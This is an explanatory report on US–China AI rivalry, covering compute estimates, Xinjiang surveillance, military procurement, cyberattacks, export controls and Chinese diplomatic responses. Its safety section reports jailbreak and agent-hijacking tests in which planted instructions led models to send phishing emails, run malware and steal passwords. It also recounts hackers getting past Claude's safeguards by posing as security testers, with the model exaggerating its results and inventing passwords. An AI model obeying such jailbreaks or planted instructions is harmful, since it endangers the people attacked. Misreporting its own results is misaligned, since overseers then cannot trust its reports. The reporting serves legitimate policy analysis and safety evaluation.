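Chinese companies own Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 they owned just over 5 percent of all the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and, because it measures ownership, would also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power from its demand for AI, at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. A colleague who counted supply without seeing that number got nearly the same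 result, though both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

Epoch forecasts that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times that much memory in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach about 11 percent. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei in 2030 would make 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on company roadmaps and on the controls staying in place.

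China has about a twentieth of the United States' computing power, but its models are only months behind. This is most likely because matching a level of capability that others have already reached takes much less computing power than getting there first. The fact that China has followed closely is therefore weak evidence that it is about to lead.

Amodei's scenario also depends on a government running millions of copies of a powerful model. Because of its shortage of chips, China could run far fewer copies, even with a model as good as the best American one.

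### Surveillance and repression

The strongest evidence about China's conduct comes from Xinjiang, a region in western China where the government began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale in 2017. Human Rights Watch obtained an app used by the Xinjiang police and reverse-engineered it with Cure53, a Berlin security firm. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the app fed a central database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform and told officers whom to investigate. The reasons for investigating someone included avoiding their own front door and using an unusual amount of electricity.

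Later in 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese government documents known as the China Cables. According to one, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and criminally detained another 706. The UN human rights office interviewed 40 former residents and examined official documents and satellite images. In August 2022 it concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

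The app's code, the leaked records and the witness accounts are separate sources that agree, which makes this one of the best-supported claims in the dispute. Chinese officials have called the leaked documents fabricated. They describe the camps as vocational centers that countered extremism and say that everyone had left by the end of 2019.

It is less clear what more advanced AI would add. The rules Human Rights Watch found were simple, such as flagging a driver who was not the car's registered owner, and the platform still depended on large numbers of police to knock on doors. Xinjiang shows that the Chinese government will use whatever tools it has for repression. Amodei's fear that AI could make such repression possible without so many police is still a prediction.

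CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese, at about the same rate as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This censorship limits what people in China can learn from the model much more than what foreigners can.

Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems abroad. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used news reports and other public sources to survey 176 countries. It found Chinese suppliers in 63 of them, with Huawei alone in at least 50, and American suppliers in 32. The count is several years old. It also does not separate legitimate policing from abuse, so it cannot be used to determine whether governments became more repressive after they bought the equipment.

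An Associated Press investigation published in September 2025 found that American technology companies had, to a large degree, designed and built the Chinese surveillance state. The investigation drew on procurement records and on leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company. Beijing is still responsible for the repression, but the finding weakens the idea that the danger comes only from technology developed in China.

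### Military use and cyberattacks

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes records of many of its purchases. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 66,000 of these records from 2020 for *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, and most of the suppliers were not under American sanctions or export restrictions.

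In October 2025 Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and tenders, and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. A tender shows that a unit wants something, but not what it received or whether it worked, and companies have commercial reasons to advertise their use of well-known models. In 2024 Reuters reported that some PLA researchers had also used an American model, Meta's open-weight Llama, to build a military chatbot.

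By the same test, American AI companies are at least as close to their armed forces as Chinese companies are to theirs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Military purchasing is well documented in both countries and cannot by itself justify fearing one more than the other. That judgment depends on what each country would do with its armed forces, for example over Taiwan, which can't be learned from procurement records.

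Cyberattacks are better evidence of hostile intent. In February 2024 the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and allied agencies said that a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies based this on investigations inside victims' networks. They argued that the targets made little sense for ordinary spying and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt the systems in a crisis. Microsoft had described the same group nine months earlier. China denies involvement, and its national computer virus center has called the story an American invention.

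None of that required advanced AI. In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of an operation that did. The company said a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a small number of cases, and expressed high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. By Anthropic's account, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it sometimes exaggerated its results or invented passwords. Only Anthropic could see the accounts involved, and outside security researchers complained that it had published few technical details they could check. The attribution is plausible but much less certain than the one for Volt Typhoon.

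In that case, the hackers chose an American model and got past its safeguards by pretending to be security testers. Chinese attackers may not need China to lead in AI, so keeping American systems secure could matter as much as staying ahead.

The US hacks China too. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, citing agency documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the center that keeps the country's official time, and listed 42 hacking tools that it said the agency had used. That accusation rests on the ministry's word. The public evidence that China has positioned itself to damage civilian infrastructure is more specific than any that the US has done the same to China, although US secrecy could explain part of the difference.

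### How safe Chinese models are

In September 2025 CAISI published the test that American officials cite most often. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, running DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of using the company's service.

The safety tests used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to ignore its safety training. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American reference models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the material the agents were working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely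 to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models. In simulations, the hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

One reason for caution is that CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, and its report called Chinese models "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted. Another is that running the weights locally removes any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, while the closed American models in the comparison, such as GPT-5, normally come with their developers' protections. The local test is still the fair one for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without filters.

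Later tests by private groups reached similar results. In *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor also worked without changes. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and weapons-related biology, and the model refused none of them.

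CAISI's own 2026 results on GLM-5.2 are more mixed. The model would help develop software exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. But it appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Z.ai also changed how it releases models, holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

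GLM-5.3 could still be used for harm despite the delay. In October Epoch AI reported that the model had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Once a company, Chinese or American, releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards.

All these tests measure misuse. They provide very little evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses every harmful request could still act against its developers' wishes. Amodei's claim that Chinese laboratories take greater risks with uncontrolled AI needs evidence about how they train, test and contain their strongest systems, and there is much less public evidence about those practices.

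### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward that goal. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the commission had offered little evidence of such a race.

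Official Chinese policy mostly emphasizes putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan's main targets are for new kinds of AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Four months earlier Xi had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. A government focused on spreading AI would also favor cheap models that anyone can download, which is what Chinese companies publish.

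Beijing's approach to chips fits this reading too. The government has pushed data centers to use Chinese chips, which Tom's Hardware judges to be five to ten years behind American ones. If Beijing expected the first country to reach superintelligence to win everything, it would probably want every Nvidia chip it could get. Instead, it seems willing to give up some speed for independence from American suppliers.

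The evidence that China is racing includes its companies' stated goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial general intelligence only a starting point and said the final aim was superintelligence. The Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI in April 2023. Huawei's actions also show how badly it wants computing power. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million worth of advanced chip wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a shell company and stockpiled foreign memory chips before American controls took effect.

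A chip shortage could make a country look uninterested in racing even if it wants to. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese companies may be publishing small, efficient models and pursuing practical uses because they lack the chips to train anything bigger. Money may now be a constraint too, because China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

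If the chip shortage eases, Chinese companies would mostly use the extra chips to run existing models for factories, hospitals and offices if diffusion is a real choice, or for much larger training runs if it is a response to scarcity. Beijing's push for domestic chips is the best evidence for a real choice, because the government gave up computing power it could have had. But companies can pursue superintelligence while the state pays for adoption, and the state could change its priorities quickly if it came to believe that superintelligence was close.

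The same confusion between companies and governments affects Chinese views of the US. Several American companies openly aim for superintelligence, and Trump talks about winning, but neither proves that Washington plans to use superintelligence to dominate China.

### Which premises hold up

The claims about China's past conduct are the best supported. The Chinese government has used software to select people for mass detention, and its hackers have been inside American infrastructure for years. The PLA buys commercial AI, but so does the Pentagon. Technical tests also support the claims that Chinese models are months behind American ones and that their safeguards are far easier to get past. Estimates of compute are less exact, but the gap between the two countries is so large that even big errors would not close it.

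People still disagree about whether Chinese laboratories are more careless about losing control of AI, and about whether Beijing wants superintelligence or mainly wants AI throughout its economy. The evidence on both questions is thin or open to more than one reading.

The claims that make a Chinese lead in AI sound catastrophic are forecasts, including that China could overtake the US despite its shortage of chips, that a lead would quickly turn into military power, and that the gap would then keep growing. Evidence about Xinjiang or Volt Typhoon cannot confirm these forecasts, but it gives a reason to take them seriously because it shows how the Chinese government has used the power it already has.

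## How claims about the rival have shaped policy in Washington and Beijing

Both governments have acted on these forecasts without waiting for proof. In Washington, warnings about China become policy most easily through the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American technology may go abroad, and under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 it can issue a final rule without first seeking public comment. Binding safety rules for AI companies would normally need an act of Congress. This is one reason warnings about China have led to many limits on chip exports but hardly any binding federal limits on American AI.

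### The chip controls of 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced that Washington would no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible", according to the prepared text of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said export controls had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and argued that such controls could wear down an adversary over time.

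Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department issued rules requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China, along with the tools needed to make them. The controls on tools took effect that day, and those on chips on October 21. The department would normally refuse applications to supply advanced Chinese-owned factories, under a policy called a "presumption of denial". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said China used advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary, added that China wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030 and was using its supercomputing to watch its own citizens.

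These official reasons were narrower than Sullivan's. A rule aimed only at weapons and surveillance could have targeted the army, the police and their suppliers, but the actual rule also covered chips for hospitals and online shops. Officials could reply that they cannot know who will end up using a chip. Still, Sullivan's speech suggests that holding back Chinese computing as a whole was an aim in itself.

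The idea of using chips for this purpose came partly from people who were worried about AI in general. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay that opposes the controls, traces it to researchers who saw compute as the part of AI development that governments could most easily restrict. At first they wanted to prevent misuse by anyone, but around 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China. By then, former staff of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also produced the study of Chinese military purchases, were working in the White House and the Commerce Department. According to the essay, they heavily influenced Sullivan. His speech and the October rule both follow the argument closely, though the shared staff do not prove that the idea caused the policy.

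Commercial motives cannot explain the 2022 rule, because it made American chipmakers lose some of their Chinese customers. The Cairo Review essay puts the cost to the chip industry of all the controls, including the cost to Nvidia, AMD and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Selling chips to the same rival

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, set quotas for many countries and put controls on the weights of advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. At the same time, the Commerce Department warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's AI chips "risks violating" American export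 rules. Trump was easing Biden's limits on other countries while putting more pressure on China's main chipmaker.

US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within Biden's export limits. The Commerce Department blocked it in April 2025 and let sales resume in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who persuaded Trump that the US was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company had suggested letting China have leading American hardware.

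Officials gave several reasons for the July decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell the Chinese enough chips to get their developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed selling China the best chips but wanted Nvidia to take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Lutnick also tied the sales to trade talks about rare earths, which are used in magnets that carmakers need (NTD, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*).

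Three days after Lutnick's interview, the Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a House panel on China, objected in a letter to him. The committee argued that Chinese companies should not have the H20 because it was far better than anything Huawei could make. Lutnick accepted that the chip was better than Chinese ones and thought this was why Chinese companies would keep buying it. Both feared the same rival, but they disagreed about who gains more from a sale. People who want tighter rules think each chip adds computing power for Chinese AI, while people who want looser rules think each sale takes revenue from Huawei and leaves a developer with software that is hard to move off Nvidia's chips.

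Both effects are real, but the case for tighter rules is stronger in the short run. Epoch AI estimates that a memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can sell everything it produces, Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. The plan to make China dependent on American chips also works only if Beijing allows it, since the Chinese government can tell its companies what to buy.

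In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, with 25 percent of the money going to the US government. Lutnick had said in July that the US did not sell China even its second-best chips, and the H200 was Nvidia's second-best (Reuters, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025). Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell and the forthcoming Rubin, stayed off limits (Fortune, 2025). Trump said the policy would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security" (Washington Examiner, *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China*, 2025). The 25 percent fee would not reduce the danger from the chips, though the conditions might.

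In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with a case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

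Under the new policy, a Chinese company could apply for H200s for use in China with some hope of approval, but its subsidiary in another country still faced the presumption of denial. On May 31, 2026, the department confirmed that its license requirement for advanced chips covered such subsidiaries wherever they were (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

By May 11, 2026, the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The H200 is at least as fast as the H100, so the approved chips would have provided roughly as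 much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Most of the H200 chips seem never to have reached China. Beijing declined to import them in large volumes, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them. The sales policy therefore gave China less computing power than its critics feared, and did less to keep Chinese developers dependent than Lutnick had hoped.

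### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time on them in other countries. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The scandal made a dispute within the cabinet public. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. In Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*, Bessent says that four departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen". The list is a register of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. Trump suggested that Lutnick had delayed because acting could have caused "a blow-up with China".

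On November 16 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, which it described, unusually, as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said the wording suggested that someone had pushed a reluctant department to finish the rule, according to Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* (2026).

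The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule can also apply to chips a data center already owns if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a license is needed if a company from a third country rents the chips to train models for Chinese clients. Separately, anyone sending certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, unless the recipient is an American company or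 its subsidiary.

The rule also formally repealed Biden's Diffusion Rule, although it is stricter on small orders. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the older rule let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a license. The law firm also doubts that the department has the authority for everything in the new rule. The department used to say that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

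John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the Commerce rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thought the real cause was the Nvidia scandal. The scandal may explain the rule's timing but not its origin, since The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported in August that officials were already drafting such a rule.

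### The China argument over rules at home

The same fear of China has served as an argument against regulating American companies. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on its cover. Mediaite's *Trump Announces That China Will Pay the U.S. ‘$25%’* quotes the plan's central claim that winning was imperative, "just like we won the space race". The plan called for fewer rules and advised the government not to send AI funding to states with burdensome AI laws. In December 2025, three days after approving the H200 sales, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order said the US was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

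Trump gave a similar answer to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. He asked American companies not to slow down, so that they would stay ahead of China. Before Xi's visit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and, according to Mint, added that this was China's position too. He was thus describing China both as a rival that would exploit any restraint and as a government that saw no need for it. During the visit, however, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

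Trump has since said "I don't mind guardrails", and the administration has not rejected safety checks altogether. In July it was discussing voluntary standards for new model releases with the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and a voluntary review of models followed in August. Voluntary checks fit the race argument because a company can decline a check it thinks will take too long.

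Amodei uses the same rival to argue for binding rules. In his view, tighter chip controls on China give American companies more time for outside evaluators and for tests that a model must pass before release. Anthropic said much less about China in its earlier warnings. In a June report on self-improving AI, the company said that a pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop and to check on each other. Goldstein (2026) notes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the report never used the word "China".

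Leavy objects that audits would hurt the US in the competition over open-weight models. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would stop American companies from publishing weights. Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. This is a serious drawback, and it would hurt Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, less than companies that publish their weights.

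If the American lead is several months and an audit takes a few weeks, the race with China is a weak reason to refuse the audit, but a much better reason to refuse a year-long pause. Trump and Bessent have mostly argued against pauses and slowdowns, so they have largely left the case for audits unanswered.

### Access to American models

In 2026 the US government also began to treat American models as technology that China might take. That spring the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, as TAG24 reported. By July officials were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. The security agencies made their accusation about distillation in September.

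Limiting the use of Chinese open models would not stop distillation, but it would protect American companies from a cheap competitor. The weak safeguards of many of these models are a better reason to restrict them, but that reason is unrelated to theft and applies equally to an American open model that is easy to misuse.

In the most drastic step, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Goldstein wrote that the department cited undefined national security concerns. The Washington Examiner reported instead in July that the administration had pressured Anthropic to disable the models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

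On either account, the measure was much broader than a danger from China would justify. It cut off users in allied countries, and Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies. If the worry was hackers using false identities, a nationality rule would stop only those who admitted to being foreign. A worldwide shutdown would stop the hackers, but it would also cut off every honest customer.

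The order also restored, for one company, part of Biden's Diffusion Rule, which Trump had dropped in 2025. That rule had included controls on model weights, with published criteria and a licensing process. The new order covered access to models and gave no clear reason, so other companies could not tell what would lead to a similar order. It came in the same month as reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking. Both events were useful evidence for Chinese officials who say that Washington treats AI as a weapon.

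### Beijing's case for self-reliance

Chinese leaders justify their campaign for technological self-reliance by saying that the US is trying to contain China. Xi and the Politburo set the direction, and regulators carry it out, often through unpublished instructions to companies. At a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, the month Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, Xi called for self-reliance and for AI hardware and software under Chinese control.

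China's campaign to produce its own chips began before the American chip controls. China set up a state investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 set goals for domestic production. The controls made the campaign more urgent and easier to defend to Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia's chips.

China's treatment of the H20 shows how a claim about the rival can lead to an order to companies. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Lutnick's remark about addiction, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained back doors, hidden means of outside access or control. Nvidia denied that it did. Officials then told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than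 expected* reported that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's words insulting. Phenomenal World links their anger to the nineteenth century, when Western powers forced China to accept opium imports.

Beijing did not need to invent a threat narrative, because Lutnick had said publicly that the sales were meant to make China dependent. Washington's reversals also supported the Chinese case. A company that built a data center around the H20 in early 2025 would have lost its supply in April and regained it in July. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the supply of American chips was too unreliable to depend on, even when Washington allowed sales.

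Beijing also wanted to protect domestic chipmakers, since any order a Chinese company could not place with Nvidia might go to Huawei. Beijing had complained about US chip controls, but by the time Trump allowed H200 sales to China, it had told companies not to use American technology and was turning chips away.

However, Beijing did not apply the policy consistently. Chinese companies kept renting American chips abroad, and there is little sign that their government tried to stop them. When Washington restricted this in November, Guo accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security". If China could already do without American computing power, the rule would have done it little harm. The protest suggests that self-reliance is still a goal, and that Chinese companies need foreign chips until they reach it.

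In the spring of 2026 Beijing also blocked Meta from buying Manus, a Chinese-founded AI agent company. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta agreed to the purchase. China's commerce ministry had said in January that it would check the deal against Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. The reasoning resembles that of the American rule on Chinese subsidiaries, which gives more weight to a company's origin than to its location. Beijing could say that it was keeping valuable technology from a rival that denies China chips. By blocking the deal, it also warned other Chinese founders that they could not simply move abroad and sell to an American buyer.

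### When policy went against the claim

Washington has not always acted on its own warnings about China when doing so would hurt other American interests, which suggests that it does not fully believe them. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to any company that listed organizations own by 50 percent or more. The Affiliates Rule, as companies called it, closed a gap that let blacklisted companies buy through subsidiaries. In early October China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. After trade talks, the department suspended the rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension was set to run until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

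Chinese subsidiaries were no less of a security problem in November than in September, but China had shown how it could retaliate. A senior official told The Wall Street Journal that the administration had at one point been warned that every American car plant would shut within two or three months without more Chinese magnets. Trade pressure outweighed the security claim in this case, and Trump's explanation for the delay over Megaspeed suggests that it did so again in 2026.

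Claims about China still limited how far trade could push policy. Through three rounds of loosening and tightening, Trump never approved the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. On November 20, 2026, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump and his officials bargained over less advanced chips and over when to enforce the rules. The 2022 controls are the clearest case in which a claim about China drove policy, because they hurt American companies and came before any trade deal was in sight.

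It is harder to tell how much fear of China shaped domestic regulation, because the industry also wanted fewer rules and the policy would look the same whichever mattered more. The best clue comes from one week in December 2025, when Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 chip to China and told states that their AI laws could cost the US the race. A supporter could say that selling the H200 would help the US win by keeping Chinese developers on American technology. But few state laws could have helped Chinese AI as directly as several hundred thousand H200s, and the administration accepted that risk while treating the laws as a danger.

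Official wording is little help in separating motives. The January 2026 rule that loosened chip sales described the change as necessary for national security, as earlier rules had when tightening them. The conditions officials attach and the consequences they accept are better evidence of what they believe. Bessent, for example, pressed for months to act against Megaspeed, even at the risk of a confrontation with Beijing. But on November 20, the day after a House committee published the list of approved H200 sales, he said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary. He pointed out that China was buying few of them and said it was probably many years behind in making its own.

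## China's reply and its plan for global rules

Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople usually respond to American claims about China's AI by objecting that such claims do harm, then pointing to the international rules and institutions that China has proposed. They seldom dispute the claims individually.

### What the spokespeople said

Mao Ning gave a mild version of this reply on June 5, 2026, naming no American policy. A reporter for the state broadcaster CCTV had asked about Western commentary that the AI race was now a contest between China and the US and would probably divide the world into technological blocs. Mao answered that AI should not belong to the major countries or be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). State media asked the ministry several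 similar questions in 2026, which suggests that the ministry wanted occasions to make this point.

Guo Jiakun spoke more sharply on September 14, when a reporter asked about an American AI company's claim that Chinese AI threatened the US. Guo first said that AI concerns the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He then said, in literal translation, that spreading all kinds of threat narratives and engaging in confrontation and malicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance (散播各种威胁叙事，搞对抗和恶意竞争，只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程). He added that this was in no party's interest. The English version in Global Times stays close to the Chinese, while Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) is looser.

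| Version | 散播各种威胁叙事 | 搞对抗 | 恶意竞争 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | spreading all kinds of threat narratives | engaging in confrontation | malicious competition |
| Global Times | spreading threat narratives | provoking confrontation | malicious competition |
| Xinhua | fear-mongering | confrontation | vicious competition |

"Fear-mongering" changes the meaning by implying that the speaker is exaggerating on purpose and by omitting what people are supposed to fear. That weekend, Amodei had warned that AI could escape human control and that China could use a lead in AI against other countries. An English reader could conclude that Guo was dismissing both warnings, but the Chinese phrase, which answered a question about China as a threat, most naturally refers only to the one about China.

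Guo's statement the next day supports the narrower reading, because a government that dismissed the danger from AI as mere fear-mongering would not have made it. Guo called for stronger safeguards and said that China took seriously both the risks inherent in the technology and the secondary risks from its use, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

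The Chinese sentence also leaves open whether threat narratives cause confrontation. Guo listed them alongside malicious competition and blamed all of them for disrupting governance. One can reasonably infer that Beijing thinks the narratives lead to confrontation, and Global Times' word "provoking" encourages that reading, but Guo did not say so. The ministry had already objected to "decoupling" and malicious competition in AI in July 2024, as Global Times (2024) reported, so it did not invent this language for Amodei.

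### Which American policies the reply answers

Guo called AI a precious asset that all humanity shares. On that view, a government that withholds chips or models is keeping other people from something that partly belongs to them. The claim is a response to American export controls and to the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. It also makes the American complaint about distillation look petty, because copying from a shared asset sounds less like theft.

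This part of the reply is mainly for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Few of them can build frontier AI, and most depend on someone else's chips and models. On September 9 Mao told a Xinhua reporter that China "never pulls up the ladder from any country", citing the affordable equipment and technology it sells to developing countries as evidence (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). But Beijing does not always treat its own technology as a common asset. For example, it blocked the sale of Manus.

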